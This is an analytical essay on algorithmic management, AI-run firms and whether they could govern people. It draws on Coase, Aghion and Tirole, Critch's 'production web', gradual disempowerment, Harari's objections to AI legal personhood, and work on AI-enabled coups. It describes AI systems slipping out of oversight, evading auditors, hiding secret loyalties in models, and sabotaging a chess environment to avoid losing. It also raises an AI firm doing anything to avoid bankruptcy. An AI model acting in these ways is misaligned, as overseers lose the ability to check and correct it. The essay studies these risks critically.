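# Algorithmic Management, AI-Run Firms and Private Rule by Companies

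## How firms delegate, and what it means for a firm to govern

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. Examples include a program that fills a supermarket's weekly rota and an app that offers a courier deliveries and lowers his rating when he declines one. In most firms that use such tools, people still set the prices, the budget and the strategy. Some companies have begun testing AI systems in those jobs too, as managers and even as chief executives.

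This raises a political question as well as a commercial one, because the public does not elect companies. If AI systems came to run firms that dominated a market or supplied things a government could not do without, those firms could make decisions that bind large numbers of people without being accountable to them. Whether this is realistic depends on facts about software, company law, markets and states, and on what "control" means, since people in this debate use the word in several ways.

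The software need not be sophisticated. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, defines algorithmic management so broadly that it includes programs with no AI. It lists fifteen uses, from allocating schedules to sanctioning poor performance, and counts a firm as a user if it has one such tool. We can therefore infer little about who is in charge of a firm from its use of algorithmic management.

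### Why firms give orders

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist. Economists of his day described an economy that prices coordinate with nobody in command. If a kind of labour earns more in one trade than in another, workers move until the difference disappears. Coase pointed out that this description fails inside a firm, where a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to. He called firms "islands of conscious power", a phrase he borrowed from another economist.

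Coase argued that using a market is costly because a buyer has to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces these contracts with one, under which the worker agrees, for a wage, to obey directions within certain limits. The contract states only the limits because the employer cannot know in advance which tasks will need doing. Coase noted that a contract with no limits would be voluntary slavery, and the law would not enforce it. Firms grow until organising one more transaction inside the firm costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. AI could change either cost, and so could make firms larger or smaller.

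On this account, every firm with employees exercises some authority, and firms did so long before scheduling software existed. Coase found the same idea in the law of his time, which distinguished employees from independent contractors by the employer's right to say when to work, what to do and how to do it. He also admitted that there is no hard line between firm and market, since the amount of direction can vary. A company may call its couriers contractors while using an app to fix the order, route and time allowed for every job. Under Coase's test, their status would depend on that control rather than on what the company calls them.

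### Formal and real authority

Coase's employer gives the orders, but in a large organisation the person with the right to give an order often knows less about the matter than the person who will carry it out. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but usually little control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, yet they often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions propose.

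Aghion and Tirole explain this with a model of a superior and a subordinate who have to choose one project from several that look alike at the outset. At least one would be bad enough that a person who knows nothing does better to choose none than to pick blindly. By putting in effort the superior learns what every project would yield with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If she is uninformed and he is informed, he proposes his favourite, which on average is worth a fraction α of *B* to her. They call α congruence: it measures how far the two want the same thing. Her expected payoff is

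$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where the last term is the cost of the time she spends studying. The middle term covers the cases where he decides. She could overrule him in every one of them, but without information she would probably replace his proposal with something worse, so she signs. He has real authority and no formal authority whatever.

The superior should study until the cost of a little more effort equals its benefit, which in the model is (1 − α*e*)*B*. If the subordinate always has a proposal ready, so that *e* is 1, more study is worth up to half of *B* when α is 0.5 and a twentieth when α is 0.95. A sensible superior therefore studies less as her subordinate becomes more reliable, which also makes her less likely to notice if he stops being reliable. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior also endorses proposals she would otherwise have examined when she has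 too many people to oversee or too little time before the decision is due. Both conditions are normal where a program produces thousands of proposals.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior may give up formal authority because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has little reason to learn anything. When the subordinate is a program, this concern applies only to the person checking it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an employer who can give a decision to a human or to an AI. When she needs the human to keep making an effort, she becomes more likely to let the human decide, and she may even invest less in making the AI reliable. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), in its account of the work, warned of people who "fall asleep at the wheel".

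A system can also gain real authority by drawing up the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the sign-off. Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argued this in *Behavioural feasible set*, which applied Aghion and Tirole's distinction to commercial AI models. Park adds the vendor, which the 1997 model leaves out. The vendor decides which values the AI model's training will favour before any customer sees the model, and customers can adjust prompts and workflows but not that training. Park calls this arrangement "stacked delegation".

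To test how much this matters, Park gave models twenty business scenarios, each with two defensible options, and varied the circumstances to see whether the recommendation would change. He compared two versions of one openly available model, before and after the vendor trained it in values such as honesty and harm avoidance. The trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation. Park left out firms that train their own models. For other firms, the test suggests that a manager who dislikes the advice may be unable to get different advice by asking differently, though she remains responsible for the decision. Managers seem to worry about this responsibility. Among those in the OECD survey who use algorithmic management, the most common concern, reported by 28%, was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong.

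### Ten thousand dispatch decisions

Suppose a delivery company's software makes 10,000 dispatch decisions a day, each sending a courier to an address, and one manager has the right to change any of them. If she reviews 200 and changes 10, the other 9,990, or 99.9%, stand as the software made them, although she had formal authority over all of them. Working harder would not help her much, because checking all 10,000 at a minute each would take 21 people a full eight-hour shift.

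A low override rate alone cannot show that the software runs the dispatch floor, because it may also mean that the software does what the manager wants. She left 190 of the 200 decisions she saw unchanged. If those 200 were a random sample and she examined them properly, she agrees with about 95% of the software's decisions and would have changed about 500 of the 10,000 if she had checked them all. In that case, she would have made about 9,500 of the decisions the same way herself, and about 490 that she would have changed went out without her seeing them.

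Both conditions matter. If the software sends her the cases where it is least certain, her sample is worse than the average and 490 is too high. If she glances at each case for five seconds, her agreement is weak evidence and the true figure could be much larger. Aghion and Tirole considered measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warned that the count needs correcting because subordinates don't make proposals they know will fail. Similarly, when engineers retrain a dispatch program on the manager's past corrections, she overrides it less because her preferences have shaped it, and the decline would be a sign of her control.

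A manager may also be able to find out but prefer not to. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from deliberate forbearance, where a superior steps in on important matters and leaves the small ones alone. A manager who ignores the order of parcels but reads every proposed dismissal keeps a good deal of real authority while rarely intervening. Counting her interventions is therefore less informative than asking whether, if she wanted a different result, she would learn that something was wrong, could change it in time, and could make the change last.

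### Four degrees of delegation

The extent to which firms delegate decisions to software can be divided into four degrees. At the lowest, the software gives *advice*, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. At the second, the software sets a *default a human can change*, which takes effect unless someone steps in first. At the third, the software makes a *decision reviewed afterwards*, which a person may later look at and reverse. At the highest, the software makes a *decision nobody reviews*.

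A firm can change a workplace by turning an AI's advice into a default, even if the software's output stays the same. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) gives the example of an AI that recommends how to share out work. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the same recommendations become assignments, and the burden of justification shifts to employees who want to override them.

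Aghion and Tirole showed a weakness in reviewing human subordinates' decisions afterwards. Reversing a project already under way causes some loss, so a superior who discovers a mistake will undo it only when leaving it would cause a larger one. She lets smaller mistakes stand even though she knows about them. This hardly matters for decisions about parcels, but it matters a great deal for dismissals, because most of the harm from a wrong decision falls on a worker who may have missed the rent by the time anyone reads the file.

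*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats delegation as a sliding scale. The executed decision is a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an independently validated process, with a weight from zero to one. This suits quantities, such as how much stock to order, but not yes-or-no decisions such as whether to dismiss someone, for which the four degrees are more useful.

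A firm's official procedure may also misstate how much it has delegated. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), human approval is substantive only when the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. The paper is about laboratories, but the same conditions apply to a dispatch office. If a sign-off doesn't meet them, the system officially only gives advice, but in practice its recommendations take effect with little real review.

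Firms have reasons to move towards full delegation to AI. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model in which the final decision should go to whoever corrects the most errors for each new one they introduce. They write that this is likely to be a person at present, but that further progress could give AI the final decision or leave people out entirely. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which handing the whole task to an AI beat every combination of human and AI. But fact-checking has right answers, whereas people arguing over who deserves a bonus may disagree about what counts as an error, and whoever settles that question is already exercising authority.

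### From running a firm to governing people

An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make most operating decisions, whether or not humans own it or hold its offices. The definition depends on real authority, so a company whose human directors sign whatever the system proposes would qualify. Counting decisions is not enough to tell whether a firm is AI-run. The delivery company automates 10,000 dispatches a day, but it is not AI-run if people still set its prices, choose its suppliers and decide whom to hire. OpenAI has described something similar as the last of five stages of AI development, "AI systems that can function as entire entities" (quoted in Hadfield and Koh).

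Running a firm does not in itself amount to governing people. Coase contrasted firms with state planning: governments impose planning on industry, whereas firms arise voluntarily. An employer's orders bind people who agreed to take them and who can leave. A firm governs de facto when it sets and enforces rules that people cannot practically avoid, without a legal mandate to govern them. A courier in a city with six delivery companies can leave one over a bad dispatch rule. If one company handles every delivery in the region and he has no other trade, its rule about declined jobs affects him much as a by-law would, except that he had no vote on it. Customers, suppliers and governments can be in the same position when the switching cost (the money, time and disruption needed to replace a supplier) is high enough.

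Some scholars would go further and say that the AI itself governs. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that certain advanced systems have become "de facto centers of power", a fourth kind of actor in society beside people, the state and enterprises. Their claim is about what the systems do, not whether they are conscious or are persons, and they point to systems that screen job applicants and determine loan approvals with little human involvement. These examples show that software makes consequential decisions, but they don't settle who has real authority over them, because a bank that can inspect, retune or replace its loan system may be using it to carry out the bank's own policy.

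The fear that AI-run firms might amount to unelected rule rests on a chain of five links:

1. Software manages workers.
2. AI runs the firm.
3. No human is effectively in charge.
4. The firm dominates its market.
5. A state that depends on the firm gives way to it.

Each link can hold or fail separately. The delivery company has the first without the second. An owner who understands her AI-run shop, checks its books and can switch the system off has the second without the third. A vending business run by a program without effective human oversight could have the third but be too small for anyone to notice. Many firms with human managers have dominated their markets, and a state can depend on such a firm for a single vital service. Evidence for one link is therefore not evidence for the next, though a common cause, such as much more capable AI systems, might strengthen several together.

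Views on the chain fall roughly into three camps. One holds that AI-run firms could escape everyone's control, including their owners'. Another expects the owners to stay in charge and rule through the AI, in which case the outcome could be bad even if the third link fails. The last expects competition and the state to keep AI-run firms subordinate, however many decisions those firms hand to machines.

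## The view that AI-run firms could escape everyone's control

Most people who hold this view expect managers, owners and officials to hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible business reason, until nobody can take the decisions back. They do not expect a machine to seize power. Some worry about the goals the AI systems would pursue, while others think people could lose control even if every system did exactly what its user asked.

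### A battery company without people

In *Ascended Economy?*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander (2016) imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company exists to make a profit, but the people in it want the profit for other things. Its inventor believes that technology improves human life, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

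The company then replaces the inventor with a program that optimises battery designs, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a business-running algorithm. Each change raises profits, so a board acting for its shareholders would approve it. An investment fund run by another algorithm becomes the company's owner, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between factories. Alexander then supposed that the same thing has happened everywhere, with algorithm-run banks lending to algorithm-run companies that sell to one another. Such an economy could dig mines, build factories and grow quickly by the usual statistics without producing anything a person wanted.

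Alexander himself saw a problem with this. The first companies must have sold to people and raised money from people, and later companies exist to supply those earlier ones. People should therefore still be the final customers and the "stockholders of last resort" however long the chain becomes, though he wasn't sure of this. He thought this arrangement could fail by accident if two companies formed a closed loop. A maker of mining robots that accepts payment in steel could trade forever with a steel miner that accepts payment in robots, whether or not anyone else wanted either product. He did not know whether a real economy could produce such a loop.

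Small errors could also add up. If a hundred layers of companies stand between a mine and a shopper, and each serves the next one slightly badly, the mine may end up doing something no shopper would have asked for. Alexander gave no figures, but if each layer delivered 99% of what the next one wanted and the losses multiplied, about 37% would remain after a hundred layers. At 95% per layer, less than 1% would remain. In practice, customers complain and take their business elsewhere, which corrects some of the error at each step.

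Alexander's example of a company that nobody could close is an automated version of Uber. If a government banned Uber, a programmer could write a replacement that took payment in Bitcoin and offered part of each fare to anyone who lent it computing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but Alexander thought they could not destroy the service without arresting every driver and passenger. This seems too strong, because the service would need thousands of drivers on public roads, and fining a few hundred of them would probably scare off many of the others. A firm that sold only software or financial services would be harder for a government to shut down.

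Alexander expected regulation to work badly even where the state could reach the firm. Companies already look for loopholes in rules that reduce their profits, and a far more capable AI system would find more of them. The essay describes what might happen if AI improved gradually, but Alexander thought it more likely that a superintelligent system would emerge suddenly in a laboratory, before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

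### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, filled in many of the steps in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His scenario begins with rival technology companies selling "management assistants", programs that read a firm's cash flows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can automate most of their own work by letting the software direct their staff. The tools spread through nearly every industry and sometimes replace chief executives. Firms that keep people in these jobs fall behind, so they come under strong pressure to automate too.

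Highly automated firms can close deals faster, and those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another. Robotic factories that can build almost anything join them. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can operate without input from outside companies. One firm in the web develops software that can do engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, robots and software replace all the workers at most of these firms, and the workers receive very generous retirement packages.

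Regulators lose track of the web when its firms stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and settle their trades in digital currencies. Auditors then have no trail of ordinary payments to follow. The firms still have boards, but board members can no longer tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". They are like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, who has the authority to overrule a proposal but lacks the information to judge it. The courts can't help much, because they judge antitrust cases mainly by whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting cheap goods. By the time people agree that the firms are pursuing something incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to daily life to stop. Critch's story ends in human extinction, as the web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

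Critch told the story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When citizens ask their governments to shut down the web of firms, officials conclude that this would mean fighting a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

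The fastest version of this scenario takes months. Its firms are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which use programs on a blockchain to carry out their rules. Five exist by day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. One builds free houses for the public. House prices fall, and many existing homeowners, who might otherwise demand regulation, receive cars and yachts. Governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs appear to be doing good.

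Critch retold the story to show that the result does not depend on who takes which step. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and he catches up, and it matters little who leads. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, because when one firm refuses to automate, another takes its customers. Critch therefore thought that fixing or closing individual firms would not be enough and societies would also have to reduce the competitive pressure. He did not say how much pressure would be tolerable, and wrote that this needed more work.

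His scenario also changes the fourth link in the chain from software that manages workers to a state that gives way, since no single firm has to dominate its market. Each firm in the web could have many rivals and still be unable to slow down, while the state depends on all of them together.

### What happens when institutions stop needing people

In his story, Critch says little about why governments had looked after their citizens before the web appeared. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but also without trying, because firms and governments need their work. The paper's central claim is that this need has done much to keep institutions useful to people, and that we tend to overlook it because it has always been there.

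In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have made up about 60% for over a century. Firms therefore produce mostly what households want, and most households have money to spend because firms need their work. If AI systems do that work instead, by default the money stops going to workers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. As a hypothetical example, suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. Automation triples output to 300, and the workers' share falls to 25%. They now receive 75 units, so they are richer, but they direct only a quarter of the economy's spending instead of most of it. This is relative disempowerment, and a government watching GDP and living standards might see nothing wrong. If the workers' share fell to 5%, they would receive 15 units and might be unable to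 buy necessities. Redistribution or widespread share ownership could prevent this absolute disempowerment, but the people receiving the money might still have much less say over what the economy does.

Governments have also needed people, as taxpayers and as soldiers, police officers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces on his side. States that live mainly on oil or similar income, which political scientists call rentier states, depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that the rulers of these states can keep the loyalty of the army and the elite by distributing wealth, and they expect a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to become more like a rentier state. If it also automates its police and administration, it loses two reasons to listen to its citizens at about the same time.

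The rentier comparison supports a tendency rather than a rule. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive a large income that does not come from citizens' work. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so it has not faced the full change the paper describes.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to make up for another's failure moves the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI-run firms and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens who once financed the state would depend on it, and the state would gain power over them as their own influence weakened. Firms can also use their money to change the rules. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing both policy and public attitudes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that profit from automation to do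 the same.

### Why obedient AI systems might not be enough

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its designers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies could drift away from human interests even if every system were aligned, because each would be serving a user who was under pressure.

Suppose the owners of two rival delivery companies both want people to keep reviewing dismissals and prices. If both keep the reviews, each owner values her position at 10, counting profit and control together. If only one drops them, she undercuts her rival and gets 13, while the rival gets 3. If both drop them, neither has an advantage and both have less control, so each gets 7. Each owner does better by dropping the reviews whatever her rival does, since 13 is more than 10 and 7 is more than 3. A perfectly loyal AI adviser would tell her so. Both owners would take the advice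 and end up with 7 each instead of 10.

The advisers have done nothing wrong in this example. Neither adviser works for the couriers, whose dismissals nobody now reviews, so the numbers also leave out the couriers' interests. Making the advisers more loyal or more intelligent would not change that.

Kulveit and colleagues list pressures that would push real firms the same way. Firms can copy AI systems and run them around the clock, whereas people take years to train. Employers of people must also comply with minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, which have few equivalents for software. People may stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which would leave fewer able to do the work if a firm later tried to go back to human workers. The paper proposes requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue progressively and restricting the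 assets that AI systems may own. It describes such limits as mostly stopgaps, because they would be expensive and a country that adopted them might fall behind one that did not.

### Harari's case against legal personhood

In these scenarios, an AI system needs some way to hold money and make contracts. Today a person or a company run by people usually does this for it. Legal personhood would let the system act in its own name. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in HITRECORD's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?*, defines legal personhood as the status that allows an entity to own property, open bank accounts, make donations, sign contracts, and sue and be sued.

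In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a legal category for "non-human corporations" operated by AI agents or robots. In *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, the Italian text of his reply in the *Financial Times*, Harari (2026) agreed that such companies could create enormous wealth. But he was concerned that this one legal status would allow an AI-run company to own assets, hire people, trade abroad, take people to court and donate to political campaigns without any human's approval.

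Harari then asked what would make such a company obey the law. A human chief executive fears bankruptcy, but she cares more about her own freedom and happiness, and she does not want to spend ten years in prison. An AI system cannot go to prison. Harari compared bankruptcy to death for such a system and suggested that it might do anything to avoid going bankrupt.

A fine does little to deter a firm that will fail next month unless it breaks the law. A court can fine the firm only up to the value of what it owns, and the firm was about to lose all of that anyway. Human managers of such a firm still have something to lose, because a judge can jail them. Harari's argument is strongest in this case, and it holds even if the AI system running the firm fears nothing and simply calculates which choice leaves the firm with more money.

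Harari's evidence that AI systems would cheat is weaker. He cites Palisade Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, which set models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to play a powerful chess program. By his account, the models often sabotaged the game environment when they realised they were going to lose. This shows that a system told to win may break the rules. But the experiment was a game, with no court or regulator involved, and a developer could train a business system to put legal compliance above the firm's survival. The experiment did not test whether that training would hold when the firm was about to fail.

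In a later interview reported in Ámbito's *Yuval Harari volvió a criticar la propuesta de Javier Milei*, Harari asked what would happen if an AI controlled a country's richest corporation and gave money to politicians in return for more rights for AI systems. Each donation could be legal, and the new rights would make the next donation easier.

Milei had compared his proposal to the founding of the Dutch East India Company, whose legal form helped to make Amsterdam a centre of world trade. Harari pointed to what the company did in Asia. In 1619 it conquered and burned the port of Jayakarta and built Batavia there, from which it ruled an Asian empire for its shareholders' benefit. Historians call it a company-state because it also held powers of government. Harari warned that a country recognising AI-run companies as legal persons might become a new kind of state, in effect governed by AI,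 and that its people might find it harder to rebel against.

The comparison with Batavia is limited because modern states have courts, regulators and police that can usually contain a firm, though it is disputed whether these will stay strong enough to do so. The company's history also complicates Harari's argument about prison. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) recalls that the company slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands when they resisted its demand that they trade only with it. Humans made those decisions, and prison restrains managers only where a state is willing and able to jail them. Harari's contrast between human and AI managers therefore matters most in countries whose courts already work well.

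Milei answered that legal recognition would make AI-run firms easier to regulate. Heather Alexander and Lucius Caviola (2026), who think it is too early to ban legal status for AI, report that some scholars see such status as a way to hold sophisticated systems accountable. A court can order an entity to pay only if the law recognises that entity and it has assets. Harari would presumably reply that the same assets can pay for lawyers and campaign donations, and that a fine does not frighten an AI system as prison frightens a person.

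### Could people still step in?

A reader of Alexander's essay objected that machines can take over an economy only as fast as people put them in charge, which leaves time to choose something else. He added that even if almost everyone lost their job, a few million very rich owners would still be buying things. Governments also have powers that no firm has, such as cancelling a company's registration, freezing its accounts or cutting off its electricity.

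Kulveit and colleagues accept that people can act now, but doubt that they would do so in time, because the loss would be gradual and the economy might appear to be thriving. By the time voters were alarmed, they might have less money and less leverage over a government that might rely on the firms for its revenue. Critch makes a similar point with the officials who can find no peaceful way to close the web. This reply depends on whether AI-run firms would become indispensable before people noticed a problem. If they did, the power to close them might be useless. If the dependence grew slowly and visibly, a government could keep alternative suppliers in business and keep a credible threat to close the firms. The scenarios do not establish which would happen first, and none is supported by a real case in which owners tried and failed to stop an AI-run firm.

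Critics of the production web have also complained that it lacks concrete steps. Each firm in the story is loosely "maximizing production", but shareholders want money and other things, not production for its own sake, and the story does not identify the decision at which a firm's software stopped serving them. Critch's variations on the story answer a different complaint, that events might happen in another order. The critics suspect that the systems in the story are simply misaligned, in which case better alignment would prevent the outcome. They seem to be right about the story as written, since Critch says that the firms' true objectives are opaque products of their early training, which describes misaligned systems. The case that aligned systems would not be enough therefore rests more on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and on cases like the two delivery companies.

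Good AI systems might still prevent those cases. An honest AI adviser would tell the owner that she gains by dropping the reviews, but it would also tell her that she and her rival could each have 10 instead of 7, and it could help them negotiate an agreement. If everyone had such an adviser, people would get plenty of warning, and the objection that nobody would notice would be much weaker. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that AI delegates that represent people's interests are worth developing.

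This might work for two companies. With two hundred companies in thirty countries, each owner would have to trust the others to keep the agreement, and any government could invite firms to leave it. The couriers would need their own advisers and some bargaining power, which is weakest when the companies no longer need couriers. Warnings help most when the people who receive them can still act or persuade others to. The two sides disagree about whether AI would improve cooperation between firms and states faster than it increased the rewards for abandoning that cooperation. Neither side has much evidence yet.

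### What this view predicts

If AI-run firms can escape everyone's control, even rich and determined owners would sometimes fail to change what their firms do. A majority shareholder might order a firm to stop buying farmland and be unable to tell whether it had stopped. Or the firm might stop and then lose business to rivals that kept buying. If owners instead rule through AI, they should be able to make their firms change course, and the gains should go mainly to them.

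People who trust competition expect firms to be safer when they have more rivals, since customers and workers can leave a bad firm. Critch's argument implies that firms would remove people from decisions fastest where competition was fiercest, and would drop human review even when their owners and customers wanted to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues would also expect governments to become less responsive as a smaller share of their revenue came from people's work, even if no firm dominated its market and every AI system obeyed its user.

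One proposed measure is the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. That fraction could rise under all three views, because owners and competitive markets may also favour delegation. It would be more useful to record what happens when an owner, a court or a government orders an AI-run firm to reverse a decision, including how long the firm takes to comply and whether the reversal is still in place a year later.

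## The view that a firm's owners would rule through its AI

People who hold the second view expect an AI-run firm to obey at once if its owners order it to change course. They worry that this would let a few owners or executives carry out plans that today need the cooperation of thousands of people. Many of them start from the claim that large technology companies already govern parts of ordinary life, even without AI-run firms.

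### Ruling a function instead of a territory

In *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty* (LPE Project, 2017), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued that a platform can rule a function, such as retail, transport or room rental, as a state rules a territory. He called this functional sovereignty. His main example was Amazon, which he saw as making a market because it sets the terms on which others sell.

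Amazon also settles disputes between buyers and merchants. A buyer could go to a small claims court, but these courts are overloaded, and a regular customer can hope that Amazon will want to keep her business. Each buyer who sensibly turns to Amazon instead adds a little to its authority. Pasquale thought the law had pushed buyers toward Amazon by weakening class actions and letting companies impose arbitration.

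He borrowed a definition from the jurist Robert Lee Hale, for whom government exists wherever some people can give orders and penalise those who disobey. By that definition nearly every employer governs, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson also argues with her idea of private government. De facto governance is a stricter test because people must also have no practical way to avoid the rules. By this test, Amazon probably governs a merchant who makes most of his sales through it, but mostly does not govern a shopper who could buy her garbage bags from Target by typing in her card details again.

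When Pasquale was writing, cities were bidding for Amazon's second headquarters. Chicago offered to let the company keep $1.32 billion of its workers' income tax, and Stonecrest, Georgia, offered Jeff Bezos the chance to be mayor of a 345-acre town called Amazon. Pasquale saw this as power passing from cities to a company. But Amazon chose New York and northern Virginia, then dropped New York in 2019 after local politicians and unions fought the subsidies. A company that can choose among many cities has great bargaining power over each, but a city can still refuse.

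Vili Lehdonvirta made a broader version of the argument in his book *Cloud Empires* (2022). According to *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025), he argued that people once expected the internet to free them from repressive institutions, but that the technology giants came to rule it like autocrats.

The political scientist Ian Bremmer extended the claim to world politics. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021), he described companies as sovereign over digital space, a situation he calls "technopolar". After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network the rioters had used. The companies did this without any government telling them to. Twitter's ban lasted until Elon Musk bought the company and lifted it in 2022, so a single purchase was enough to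 change the rule. Bremmer also pointed out that servers, money and staff are all in some state's territory, where its police and courts can reach them.

By 2025 Bremmer had changed his mind about where this was heading. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he wrote that neither side had won. In China the state had taken full control of its technology companies, while in the United States corporate and state power were fusing. Some founders who once hoped to escape the state now wanted to capture it. His main example was Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win the 2024 election and then received sweeping authority over federal agencies. Musk left the government within weeks of the essay and soon quarrelled publicly with Trump, which suggests that his authority depended on the president's favour.

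Singh and Reuel also reject the view that companies and governments are rivals, one of which must lose power to the other. Governments subsidise AI companies and shield them from antitrust cases, and the companies supply governments with surveillance and military tools. An owner's power may therefore grow along with the state's.

All of these companies had human executives and thousands of employees when they did these things. The technopolar thesis therefore provides evidence about the last two links in the chain, market dominance and state dependence, but little about whether AI runs the firm.

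### What an obedient workforce would change

In a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted by The Week, Bremmer wrote that technology companies answer to shareholders, employees, users and advertisers. A firm with an AI workforce would have no employees to answer to.

Rose Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she said that anyone who wants to run Amazon, invade a country or stage a coup needs many people to cooperate, which limits how extreme the plan can be. Suppose a chief executive has an illegal plan that needs 200 employees, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 cooperate and stay quiet is 0.98 to the power of 200, or less than 2%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance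 that all five do so is about 90%.

Real employees encourage or frighten one another instead of deciding independently, and an executive would choose the ones he trusted, so the true gap could be smaller. Copies of an AI model are more alike than employees are, because they have the same training. If one copy accepts an order, the other 199 probably will too. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse illegal orders, every copy may refuse, and none of them depends on the job for income. An AI workforce could therefore restrain an executive better than people do.

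Whether a firm's owners would rule through its AI depends on who trains it. Under Park's "stacked delegation", the vendor has a say in what a rented model will do, so a delivery company's owner would run into limits she did not set. The owners of a company that develops its own models could remove those limits for themselves, but few organisations are in that position. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. The view is therefore much more convincing for AI developers than for their customers.

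*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help people seize power. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it works normally for its users but serves a person they don't know about. A small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself. In a corporate version, the head of an AI company would hide a loyalty to himself in its models and sell them to ministries and the army. This would work only if his own engineers missed it or kept quiet, the models passed the buyers' tests, and the government relied on them for important work.

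Hadshar thinks softer methods are more likely than robot armies. Companies with AI workforces equivalent to millions of people might turn the public against their opponents, or give other powerful groups what they want in return for being left alone. Money would also buy power faster. Today, a billionaire who wants 100,000 more skilled workers has to find, persuade and organise them, and Coase's account of the firm explains why organising them becomes costly. With AI, he could make more copies of the AI workers he already had, at least until he ran short of chips.

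Hadshar's forecast was conditional on further progress in AI. She said that if AI had stopped improving at its late-2025 level, she would have expected only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

### Firms without employees

Jerry Davis, a sociologist at the University of Michigan's business school, thinks companies have already done much of the groundwork. In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026), he notes that the delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees, or about 340 drivers per employee. He calls the next step an "algorithmic corporation", a company with no employees that follows a core mission outsiders may not be able to see. He expects that mission to be shareholder value.

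The owners of such a company would gain partly by learning the least that each worker will accept. Suppose three couriers would do a shift for $12, $15 and $18. To hire all three at a single rate, the company has to pay each of them $18, or $54 in total. If its software can work out each courier's minimum, it pays $45 and keeps the $9 that two of them would have gained. Davis expects AI to do the same with customers and suppliers.

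His evidence on prices is suggestive but limited. In a study by the campaign group Groundwork Collective, 40 volunteers ordered the same items from the same shops through Instacart at the same time and got different prices. Instacart said it was running short, randomised tests. The study shows that a company can charge people different prices for the same goods, but if the prices were random, Instacart was not yet fitting them to what each person would pay.

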